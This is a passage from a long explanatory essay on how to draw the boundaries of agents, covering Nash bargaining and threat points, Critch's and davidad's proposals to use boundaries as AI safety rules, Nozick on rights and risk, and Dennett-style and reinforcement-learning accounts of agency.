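A more modest view is that a boundary identifies something we can try to ascribe preferences to. For *E. coli*, the membrane and flagella suggest what to count as the system, what reaches it from outside and what it can affect. We can then change the consequences of its swimming and see whether anything adapts. If something does, we still need to assume how competently it pursues its goals before we can say what it prefers.

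After the second step, we may have to return to the first. If the cell doesn't adapt but its lineage does, the lineage may be the better candidate, even though no membrane surrounds it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest automating part of this search by trying different divisions between system and environment and choosing the one with the most semantic information, but they leave this for future work. The method would favour agents that use information mainly to stay alive.

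On this view, a self-maintaining boundary is good evidence that a system may have preferences, because a system that must act to survive usually has to respond differently to different circumstances. A rock also has a clear edge, so it can be a candidate for having preferences, but it doesn't behave differently when the consequences change.

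## What do boundaries add to bargaining and to rules against harm?

Even when we know what everyone prefers, boundaries can affect what they get. Each side's share in a negotiation depends partly on what it would have if the talks failed, and a locked door or a respected property line can protect that fallback from the other side. Some researchers also hope to use boundaries to state rules against harm precisely enough for AI systems to follow.

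### Why utility has no natural zero

The bacterium with utilities of 3 for rich water and 1 for poor water would make the same choices if the numbers were 103 and 101, or 30 and 10. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which action has the highest expected utility, so an observer can't tell from an agent's choices which outcome is worth zero to it.

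This causes trouble when we compare what two agents gain. Suppose a farmer and a miller can make 10 units of profit together if they agree how to divide it, and each one's utility equals the units they receive. If we choose the split that maximizes the product of their utilities, they get 5 each. But if we add 4 to all the farmer's utilities, which doesn't change what the farmer wants, the same rule gives the farmer 3 and the miller 7.

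In 1950 the mathematician John Nash solved this problem by measuring gains from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. If u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from a deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one, the Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Adding 4 to the farmer's utilities now also adds 4 to the farmer's fallback, so the gain stays the same. Doubling the farmer's utilities doubles the product for every deal, so the same deal still has the highest product. Nash proved that this is the only rule that gives the same result after such changes, never selects a deal when another would be better for both parties, treats identical parties identically, and selects the same deal when options it would not have selected are removed.

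If, without a deal, the farmer could sell the grain unmilled for 2 and the miller would earn nothing, the farmer gets 6 and the miller gets 4. Each gains 4, so the product of their gains is 16. Giving the farmer 5 or 7 would lower the product to 15.

*«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) explains why game theory needs a rule like this. Folk theorems show that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable when players can make commitments or meet repeatedly, so we often can't predict much about what players will do from their utilities alone. Nash's rule selects one outcome, but only if we already know the disagreement point.

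### Threats that move the fallback

Now suppose the miller can burn down the farmer's barn if the talks fail, which would lower the farmer's fallback from 2 to −2. The Nash solution then gives the farmer 4 and the miller 6, so the threat moves two units to the miller even though he never carries it out.

Nash dealt with such cases in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where the parties choose their own disagreement point:

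1. Each party chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree.
2. They tell each other their threats.
3. Each demands a certain utility, without knowing the other's demand.
4. If some deal can satisfy both demands, each gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both threats take effect.

The parties can work out in advance which deal a pair of threats will lead to. In this example, the farmer's share is (10 + d₁ − d₂) / 2, so a threat helps the miller if it lowers the farmer's fallback more than the miller's.

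| What happens if talks fail | Farmer's fallback | Miller's fallback | Farmer's share | Miller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go home | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The miller burns the barn | −2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The miller burns the barn and pays a fine of 1 | −2 | −1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| The miller burns the barn and pays a fine of 5 | −2 | −5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Each destroys the other's building | −2 | −4 | 6 | 4 |

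Nash had to assume that something forces the parties to carry out their threats. Otherwise, once talks fail, a miller who faces even a small fine would rather leave the barn alone, and a farmer who knows this can ignore the threat.

Critch mentions the "coco" (cooperative-competitive) solution of Adam and Ehud Kalai, which doesn't assume a fixed disagreement point either. It splits the largest available total equally, then adjusts the shares according to how well each side would do in a contest to get ahead of the other. When the threat to burn the barn is free, this solution also gives the farmer 4 and the miller 6. It needs a resource, such as money, that the parties can pass between them. John Wentworth points out in a comment that each side's utility must also be roughly proportional to that resource over the amounts at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that this fails for the games that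 matter most.

Nash's 1953 model and the coco solution may predict quite well how hostile parties settle. They are less attractive as advice about fair division, because they reward the miller for being able to commit arson.

### A fallback that negotiation can't move

Critch proposes that boundaries supply the missing disagreement point. A fixed fallback makes sense only if something protects it from the negotiation, and for many people their home does this. Norms such as "mind your own business" help ensure that anyone who dislikes an offer can leave and be no worse off.

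To find the fallback in a particular case, he would first look for a physical boundary strong enough to protect each side. If there isn't one, a social convention may protect them instead. If there is no convention either, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's device of choosing rules before knowing whom they will favour.

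The farmer and the miller show that such an agreement might depend on how often talks fail. Someone equally likely to turn out to be either of them expects 5 units from a deal whether or not the miller can burn the barn, because the threat only moves profit from one to the other. But if one negotiation in ten breaks down, this person expects 4.6 units when the barn is safe and 4.4 when it isn't. The case for protecting the barn is therefore quite weak if talks never fail, and it gets stronger as they fail more often.

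Mutual threats lead to a similar conclusion. When each side can destroy the other's building, each gets the same share as it would if both could simply go home, but if bargaining breaks down, their combined total is −6 units instead of 2.

A boundary protects an agent's fallback but doesn't increase it. A farmer with a strong barn and no grain has little to fall back on. The miller could also lower the farmer's fallback without touching the barn, by blocking the only road to market. This limitation is serious because living systems depend on what crosses their boundaries. A cell with an intact membrane will still starve if no sugar can reach it.

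The parties may also be fighting over the boundary itself. Critch notes that wars between states are largely about violations of existing borders and where new ones will go. The parties can't use a border as their agreed fallback while they negotiate where it should be. Vladimir Nesov suggests in a comment that bargaining may then continue behind tighter boundaries. If the farmer can't protect the barn, for instance, the next negotiation might take the safety of the house as its starting point, and each failure would bring the parties closer to open conflict.

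### Would living systems come to respect boundaries?

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch conjectures that standard ways of respecting boundaries tend to emerge when living systems, even of fairly arbitrary kinds, form colonies. He calls this speculation and says he thinks "there's a theorem here", but he doesn't state or prove one.

Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 3b* that boundaries are natural Schelling points, solutions that people settle on without discussion because they stand out. He says several parties can often observe the same boundary by measuring shared information, whereas they can only infer preferences from behaviour. This is true of a fence or a membrane, but measured leakage can change with the time step and the chosen variables, so two parties may not find the same boundary. A party can also notice a boundary without respecting it, as a burglar does when climbing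 a fence.

*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* tries to give a reason to respect boundaries, using the example of "angle shooting" in poker. A player might pretend to match a bet without putting in the full amount, to see how the others react. If a table tolerates this, honest players leave for another one. The post argues that honest tables win out for the same reason cooperation can win in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

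Suppose two neighbours get 3 units each in every round in which they respect each other's boundaries, and 1 each if neither does. If only one respects the other's boundaries, the violator gets 5 and the victim 0. If a single violation ends all future respect, the violator gains 2 units now and loses 2 in every later round. Respect is then worthwhile if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another.

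Mutual violation is also stable. If your neighbour will violate your boundary whatever you do, respecting theirs only lowers your payoff from 1 to 0. Under the folk theorems, repeated play can sustain many outcomes, which is why a bargaining rule is needed and also why repeated play alone doesn't select mutual respect. The poker argument avoids this problem by letting players leave, but being able to leave safely is itself a protected fallback. The argument is much weaker when someone can't leave, or when one party is too strong for the others to punish.

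Critch's *acausal normalcy* (2023) extends the idea to civilisations that never meet but might still work out, by reasoning, which norms the others would accept. He thinks norms that require consent at a boundary are good candidates. Wei Dai asks why such civilisations wouldn't merge their utility functions instead. Critch replies that they would first have to decide whether to merge and on what terms, including how to deal with a party that exaggerates its preferences to get more. That makes boundaries relevant before any merger, but doesn't show that anyone would respect them. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms.

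### When is a crossing a violation?

Living systems constantly need to let things in, so a norm against ever crossing a boundary would be useless. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, two paramecia exchange DNA. If each cell's own decision rule keeps working and leads it to open up, the DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either. Similarly, a surgeon cuts deeper than many attackers do but doesn't violate the patient's boundary, because the patient has agreed to the cut.

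Nobody can distinguish these cases by inspecting the skin alone, and a guard that protected every patient's skin would stop the operation. The guard needs a protocol for consent, which specifies who can give permission, what counts as giving it and what it covers. In Critch's example, letting an electrician in to mend your thermostat doesn't permit them to use it to send messages from your email account, even though they would be touching only electrical equipment.

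An agent may let something across its boundary, but that isn't enough evidence that it consented. Influenza viruses bind to the surface of a cell, and the cell's own machinery then takes them in. The cell's decision rule is still working when the virus enters, so at that moment the case looks like that of the paramecia. The virus damages the rule later, so to count its entry as a violation, we have to consider the later effects as well as what the cell did at the time.

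The Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, deals with similar problems. Critch considers it one of the most direct accounts of how a powerful institution should treat people. The report requires that participants receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. A patient who doesn't know the risks of an operation lacks the relevant information, and an unconscious patient can't meet any of the requirements. A farmer who hands over the grain to save the barn agrees, but not voluntarily.

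The definition of a boundary doesn't settle whether to protect a person's decisions or the system that makes them. Protecting one usually protects the other, but the two can conflict in euthanasia. A patient who asks a doctor to end their life may meet every requirement for consent, yet the act permanently stops the decision rule that produced the consent. Helping the patient is a violation if the term means destroying the system that decides, but refusing is closer to a violation if it means overriding someone's decisions.

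### Boundaries as safety rules for AI

David "davidad" Dalrymple has proposed using boundaries to specify what AI systems must not do. He led the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) for almost three years. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", as *Safety First* explains it, is that we may be able to prevent AI catastrophes without first teaching AI everything people value. A list of prohibitions might be enough, and should be easier to write than a full account of those values.

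*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes a January 2023 comment in which he called "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" his favourite target for AI alignment. He hoped to use boundaries to formalise prohibitions on harming people and disrespecting their autonomy, and perhaps also on excluding them from cooperation. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* reproduces a post from the following month, in which he described a "night watchman" that could credibly threaten force but might do nothing except defend boundaries, including those of aggressors.

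To turn this into a specification, one would use something like Markov blankets to locate people in a model of the world, then require that the AI's actions be unlikely to cross those blankets without consent. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports that davidad expected such a rule to cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the blanket. (On Levin's reading, a tumour has stopped being part of the larger self, so even this exclusion depends on where one draws the boundary.) The same post expresses doubt that any finite list of prohibitions would be enough, because a world could satisfy all of them and still be a dystopia. For example, one can ruin a person without touching them, by killing their family or cutting them off from everyone they know.

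Supporters can accept this and add separate rules for things like clean air and water. But each addition makes the rules depend more on what people value and less on boundaries that anyone could find by measurement.

The ARIA programme has since changed direction. Its original thesis described a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed specifications. Boundary rules could have been among those specifications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so the programme would drop its plans to develop specialised ones and concentrate on mathematical tools for checking AI systems' work. By April 2026, according to ARIA, he had handed the programme to Nora Ammann.

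In the new *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann makes cybersecurity the initial focus and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The thesis doesn't mention agents' boundaries. Its example of a safety specification caps the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This doesn't require finding anyone's Markov blanket, but "nothing" can be hard to define. For software already balancing an electricity grid, it could mean holding every setting constant or switching off, and either might cause a blackout.

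Ammann also wants to use bargaining solutions to combine different people's views about acceptable risk. Many such solutions need a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties can't agree. If the system would go ahead without agreement, its developers have little reason to compromise, but if it wouldn't, the people it might harm have a veto. This fallback matters as much here as it did for the farmer and the miller, and physical boundaries don't determine it.

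### Nozick and the problem of risk

The philosopher D'Alessandro has urged people working on boundaries to read the literature that goes back to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick describes a person's rights as a line around them in "moral space", which others may not cross without consent. This line encloses whatever the person has a right to, so it can include a field across the country. Critch draws boundaries by the flow of information instead, which might leave out the field but include the bacteria in the owner's gut.

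Nozick asks why we shouldn't let anyone cross a boundary as long as they pay full compensation. One of his answers is that people would live in fear of some crossings, such as assault, even if they were certain to be compensated. Another is that paying only compensation leaves all the gains with the person who crosses. If the miller takes the farmer's grain and pays exactly what the farmer loses, the farmer ends up with 2 units and the miller with 8. If the miller needs the farmer's consent, the farmer shares in the gains and gets 6 units under the Nash bargaining solution.

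Risk is harder, because almost everything we do has some chance of crossing someone's line. A rule against all such risks would forbid driving, while a rule that allows small ones needs a threshold, which the idea of a line doesn't provide. Even a factory that imposes only a one-in-a-million risk of death on each of two million people can expect to kill two of them. Nozick's partial solution is to let society forbid some risky activities if it compensates the people the ban disadvantages, such as an epileptic who may no longer drive.

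Pollution raises the same problem, since even breathing out puts carbon dioxide into other people's air. Critch's measure of infiltration can't supply the threshold, because it measures information rather than damage. A factory that released poison at a constant rate would score zero, like the coin that always lands heads, while a harmless scent released at random moments could score higher. Nozick would permit pollution when those who benefit could afford to compensate those it harms. This test is reasonable, but it requires weighing harms against benefits, which is much of what advocates of boundary rules hoped to avoid.

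Even the location of a property line depends on local law. Walkers have a right of responsible access to most land in Scotland but to much less in England, so a walk across the same kind of hillside may be trespass in England and legal in Scotland. This need not matter for bargaining, since a conventional line can protect a fallback as long as both sides recognise it. But an AI system instructed to defend property lines would have to know the law and decide what to do when people dispute it.

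In a family, it can be unclear whose boundary a rule should protect. If parents refuse treatment for a sick child, a rule that protects the family as one agent will stop a doctor from intervening. A rule that protects each member separately may let the doctor intervene, but it may also count a parent who picks up a struggling toddler as violating the toddler's boundary. Economists face a similar choice when they model a household either as one agent or as several who bargain. Even if we found that both the family and the child have boundaries, the doctor would still have to know who can consent for the child.

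## Does the boundary depend on who is modelling the agent?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we are justified in calling something an agent whenever that description predicts its behaviour well. If he is right, where the agent ends may depend partly on what we want to predict. A doctor and an economist could then both be right to divide the same family into agents differently.

### Predicting from beliefs and desires

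Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and its physical makeup. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it probably believes and wants, and expect it to act accordingly.

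If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that they will duck. Dennett points out in *Real Patterns* (1991) that you could never reach this prediction by tracing the light from the brick to the person's eyes and the signals through their nerves. Such predictions, made from the intentional stance, are often rough but still far better than guessing. In chess, he says, the stance usually eliminates only about 90% of the legal moves, so a player with 30 options would still have three left.

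### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It describes a "device" by a rule for responding to each input, and an "agent" by a goal and how reliably the agent pursues it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, even if it only reacts to the board, because the goal of winning is much shorter to state than a list of the network's connection strengths.

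The observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal odds. If M_g is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same average for the device hypotheses, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Both averages give more weight to the hypotheses that the observer considered more plausible beforehand.

Orseau and his colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis is that the triangle responds only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move, and the agent hypothesis is that it takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional mistakes. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under one hypothesis, so lower is better. A difference of 7 means the path is about 1,100 times more probable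 under the hypothesis with the lower score.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Near 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Near 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Near 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Near 1 |
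| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The path that changes balloons counts as an agent's only because the observer allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, its agent score was 92.1, and the observer would have attributed the path to a device.

The random path shows a weakness of comparing only two kinds of hypothesis. Giving all four directions equal odds at every step would score 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. The triangle therefore gets a 92% probability of being a device even though neither hypothesis explains its movements.

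The result for the wall-follower also depends on which goals the observer considered. The observer considered only the four balloons as goals, though one could also say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows.

The boundary may also depend on the observer's computing power. Suppose the observer considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Some device programs will contain a planner that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that planner to the description, so the evidence can favour the agent hypothesis only by a fixed amount, however much behaviour we observe. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. With that penalty,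 something counts as an agent partly because the intentional stance saves us computation.

None of this locates the agent's boundary. The calculation starts from a system whose inputs and outputs someone has already identified.

### Every system has some goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which beliefs and goals we could consistently ascribe to a system if we knew how it would respond to every sequence of inputs. They represent an ascription as an imaginary world that receives the system's actions, returns its perceptions, and at each step may register a success, which the system can't directly observe. If the system's behaviour maximises the chance of at least one success, we can consistently say that it believes it is in that world and wants that success.

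This is very easy to satisfy. In a world where success is impossible, every behaviour is equally good, so we can ascribe that world to anything. Less trivially, if a system's past inputs and outputs fully determine its behaviour, there is a world in which that behaviour is the only optimal one. In that world, any deviation would permanently ruin the system's chance of success. For example, we can describe a rock as lying still because it believes that moving would prevent it from ever reaching its goal.

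A system that behaves randomly can't be the only optimal one for any world. If it is optimal for a cell to flip a coin between running and tumbling, then always running or always tumbling from that point must be at least as good. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs.

These results are a problem for any test that checks only whether behaviour is optimal for some goal, because every deterministic system passes. Orseau and colleagues can reply that a goal which requires exactly the observed behaviour takes as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so it should get very little weight. This reply is reasonable, but it again depends on the observer's choice of weights. McGregor and colleagues have no rule for choosing the best ascription, but suspect that a good one would account for a system's limited memory and reasoning.

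McGregor and colleagues also show that the beliefs we ascribe can depend on the goal. Suppose a robot must deliver a message at least once but gets no confirmation. Its first attempt has a 90% chance of working. The receiver then listens on channel A if the attempt worked and on channel B if it failed. The robot should try B next, because a second attempt matters only if the first failed. We can therefore describe the robot as believing that the receiver is on B, even though an ordinary calculation gives a 90% chance of A. They call this way of updating beliefs "value-laden filtering", because the robot updates as if it hasn't yet achieved its goal.

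*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as beliefs should, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal. This is stricter than matching outward behaviour, but the modeller still has to propose the problem the system is supposed to be solving.

### The case for frame-dependence

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. By this they mean a set of modelling choices, which is different from Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. They start from the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but split the last into having goals and adapting behaviour to pursue them. They then argue that each of the resulting four conditions requires a choice:

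1. An agent needs a boundary, and we can usually draw one in several places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how they are using it.
2. An agent must be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball merely falls. But a causal analysis can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another, and someone has to choose the variables. (Kenton and colleagues say the same of their own method for discovering agents.)
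3. An agent must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.
4. An agent must adapt. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in its rule for responding counts.

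A system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions, so whether it is one depends on all these choices.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, for later. They also leave open how to choose a frame. They seem right that nobody can apply the four conditions without making choices, but they also call those choices arbitrary, which their premises don't establish. Bohr's stick has two plausible boundaries, but a boundary that includes half the stick and one of the person's ears isn't plausible.

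Judgements about agency depend on a reference frame, as speed does. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Physicists can convert one speed into the other, and observers in both frames agree about whether she reached the dining car. Nobody has a similar rule for converting judgements about agency between frames, so it is hard to say what observers in all frames would agree on.

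### Moving a robot's motors across the line

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out the field's convention that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore usually outside the agent, and so are an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. Whatever calculates the reward is also outside the agent, even if it is inside the body, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task to learn.

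The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. Someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it, and the cube remains part of the environment.

A robot arm's motors can be modelled as part of the environment or part of the agent. If they are part of the environment, the agent's actions are the voltages it applies to them. If they are part of the agent, its actions are the forces they exert. When a worn motor stalls one time in ten, the agent in the first description still carries out every action it chooses, and the environment sometimes fails to respond. In the second description, the agent sometimes fails to perform its own action. Since it can't choose the force at will, the textbook's rule puts the motor in the environment.

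Taken literally, the rule would leave very little inside the agent, because even the voltage depends on a charged battery. In practice, the task determines the boundary. In the textbook's example of a robot that collects empty cans, the agent decides only whether to search, wait or recharge. The battery, the arm and the system that steers the robot are all part of the agent's environment. A second agent in the same robot could control the arm, and the first agent's decisions would then be part of the second agent's environment. In another of the chapter's examples, a driver's actions could be defined as muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel, the turning force on the tyres or choices of destination. The chapter leaves open whether any of these is the right level.

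Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change the optimal value of an action as well as its name. The optimal value is the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) discusses programs that process an image before passing it to a learning algorithm. Counting the processing as part of the environment rather than part of the agent generally changes the optimal values.

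Suppose a ball on a screen is equally likely to be moving left or right, and a player earns 1 point for moving a paddle the same way. Processing the screen image makes the two cases look identical. If this processing belongs to the agent, the agent's input is the original screen, and moving left is worth 1 when the ball is going left and 0 when it is going right. If it belongs to the environment, the agent receives the same input in both cases, so moving left is worth 0.5 on average.

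The values in this example depend on where we draw the boundary, but the algorithm does the same thing either way because it receives only the processed image. Jiang finds that the choice of boundary doesn't affect many existing algorithms, once we have fixed how they represent what they learn.

### Some boundaries work better for everyone

A realist can accept that we choose our descriptions and still deny that they are all equally good. Dennett defends a mild realism about beliefs, based on how much a description compresses the data.

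Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds that description. He illustrates this with images of 900 dots, arranged in black and white bars with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can describe the bars briefly and then list the exceptions at about ten bits each, which adds roughly 90 bits. If half the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as listing every dot, so describing the bars saves nothing.

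Observers may notice different patterns, but preferring a description doesn't make it shorter. Its length does depend somewhat on the language they use, but translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed amount, so the choice of language matters less as the data grow.

Boundaries can save calculation in the same way. Suppose a glider is alone on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, far enough from the edges not to reach them, and we want to know where it will be after 100 updates. Applying the rules of the Game of Life to every square at each update takes a million calculations. If we treat the glider as one object that moves one square diagonally every four updates, we only need to divide 100 by 4 to find that it will have moved 25 squares diagonally. A boundary around half the glider and a patch of empty grid gives no such shortcut. The boundary around the whole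 glider is therefore more useful to anyone who wants to know where the glider will be, whatever their reasons.

Dennett's example is a huge pattern in the Game of Life that works as a chess computer. Predicting it square by square would mean following a few trillion squares through a few hundred thousand updates. An observer who recognises that it is playing chess can often predict its next move by looking for a good one.

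We still need to explain why the shortcut works, since our choice to look at something that way doesn't explain it. For a cell, we can point to the membrane that keeps its parts together and the reactions that repair the membrane. The philosopher Jerry Fodor would also expect to find structures in the brain that correspond to each belief we successfully ascribe. Dennett thinks the pattern can be real without such structures, because natural selection can favour behaviour that follows sensible rules even if nothing inside the animal represents those rules.

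This kind of realism excludes most possible boundaries but allows more than one to be correct. In another of Dennett's examples, two people bet on the next dot in a series. One uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while the other makes fewer errors by using a complicated pattern that takes more work. Both can get rich, and neither has to be wrong. Similarly, a biologist who treats a single bacterium as the agent and another who treats its lineage as the agent could both predict well. This realism also gives us no reason to ascribe desires to a glider, since we can predict where it will go without them.

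### What four fields mean by an agent

If several boundaries can be useful, fields that predict different things will probably choose different ones. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how scientific fields model agents, treating each model as a way to compress behaviour. The boundaries in this table follow from how each field usually sets up its models.

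| Field | Standard agent | Boundary | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory | A controller that reduces the gap between a measurement and a target | Between the controller and the process it controls | Whether the measurement returns to the target after a disturbance |
| Evolutionary biology | An organism with an inherited strategy | Around each organism that reproduces | Which strategies become more common |
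| Reinforcement learning | A learner that seeks reward | At the limit of what the learner can change at will | Which actions earn the most reward over time |
| Behavioural economics | A person with a limited ability to reason about others | Around each person who decides | What people actually choose, including their mistakes |

In evolutionary biology, the agent doesn't need to choose anything. Suppose 20% of the bacteria in a colony resist an antibiotic and leave three descendants each, while the rest leave two. The average is 2.2 descendants per cell, so resistant cells make up 0.2 × 3 / 2.2, or about 27%, of the next generation. The colony becomes more resistant, although no cell has changed its behaviour. This could look like a strategy to an observer who draws the boundary around the colony.

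Behavioural economists need to include more inside the boundary, because people respond to what they expect others to do. In "level-k" models, a level-0 player chooses without strategy, and players at each higher level respond to the level below. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. Perfectly rational players who all knew that the others were rational would pick 0, but real people often don't, and behavioural economists need a model that explains why.

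Researchers in one field may model an organism as an agent while those in another model it as a mechanism. A slime mould is a single cell that can spread through a maze and settle on the shortest route between two pieces of food. Hallgren says a control theorist would model it as a network of feedback loops, while a developmental biologist would treat each region of the cell as a small agent with its own goals. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent at all, because it has no mental picture of the maze.

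His control model can be written as

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the density of material in one section of tube, ρᵢ* is its target density, and the sum covers the neighbouring sections. The first term moves each section towards its target, and the second evens out differences between neighbours. Hallgren says this model predicts that the mould will find the best route. But if every section has the same target, every section ends up with the same density, on long routes and short ones alike. For the model to pick out the shortest route, someone would have to build that route into the targets, which leaves the interesting part of the behaviour unexplained.

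Hallgren concludes that when researchers model something as an agent, their choice reflects what they want to predict and isn't the discovery of an inherent property. The comparison between fields supports the first claim better than the second. Researchers in two fields may be describing different real patterns in the same organism, as Dennett's two gamblers do. They also sometimes make conflicting predictions. According to Hallgren, the cognitive scientist's view implies that a slime mould can't learn better strategies from experience, and an experiment could show that to be false whichever stance one prefers.

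The project also has a table of which features each field's models require. The table lists only one of its five features, goal-directedness, as necessary in all six fields. Memory, for example, is necessary in behavioural economics but optional in control theory. The researchers call this an initial table, based on around 10 to 15 papers per field, and say they aren't certain it is valid. They plan to check their account of each field with an expert. Even if the entries are right, "memory" could mean a controller's current state, an animal's genome or a person's recollection of last week, so two fields that both require it may not have much in common.

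*A Natural History of Agency* (Hallgren, 2025), an unfinished earlier draft, proposes a deeper unity. It assumes that evolution favours accurate prediction and therefore that every persisting system minimises free energy. The comparison doesn't need this assumption, which is much more controversial than the comparison is. A plant can leave more descendants by growing a thicker stem without predicting anything better.

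### Using one agent to recognise another

Observers usually bring their own experience of being agents to the task of recognising others. According to the simulation theory in cognitive science, people understand one another partly by imagining what they would do in the other person's place. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, tested a version of this idea with reinforcement learning, using one trained agent as a template for finding another:

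1. They trained one agent to collect three pieces of food on a grid of 15 by 15 squares, and another, the "expert", to reach the lower-left edge. Each piece of food, or reaching the edge, earned 1 point, and every step cost 0.01.
2. They gave an observing system a copy of the food-collector's neural networks. These networks interpret what is on the grid, predict the result of each action and estimate how valuable that result would be.
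3. The observer watched the expert alongside a decoy that moved at random. Nobody told it which of them was the agent or what actions the expert was taking.
4. At each step, it predicted what would happen next by assuming that an agent similar to the food-collector was choosing the actions. It then adjusted its networks to improve the prediction, with penalties for moving too far from the template and for spreading its bets over many actions.
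5. Finally, the observer played the edge game itself, using the values it had learned.

After 35 episodes, the observer scored far higher than a random walk and nearly as high as the expert, across five runs. To do this, it had to change what the template valued, because the food-collector did not value the edge. Kuhn and his co-authors infer that the observer had implicitly distinguished the expert from the decoy.

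This is encouraging, but a random walk is an easy decoy to reject because nobody can predict it well. A decoy that ran in circles would be a better test because it would be predictable but have no goal. Kuhn and colleagues also didn't compare the observer with one that started from untrained networks, so it is unclear how much the template helped. They acknowledge that they chose a template similar to the expert and that they haven't tested the method with several real agents or with part of the grid hidden.

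Each moving thing in the grid also occupied a single square, so the observer had to learn what the expert was trying to do but not where its boundary lay. If the expert's body covered many squares, the observer would have to work out both. It might then miss agents whose bodies or ways of acting were very unlike its own, just as a person who watched a slime mould for a minute would probably mistake it for a stain.

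## Where does a person's body or mind end?

The brain has to infer where the body ends from what it sees and feels, even though people can usually tell their own hand from everything around it without thinking. A simple trick can change where the brain places that edge.

### The rubber hand

In 1998 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen sat ten people at a table, hid each person's left arm behind a screen and put a life-sized rubber arm in view. For ten minutes the psychologists stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two paintbrushes, matching the strokes as closely as they could. The participants seemed to feel the brush they saw, not the one touching them. Eight of the ten described the rubber hand as their own without prompting.

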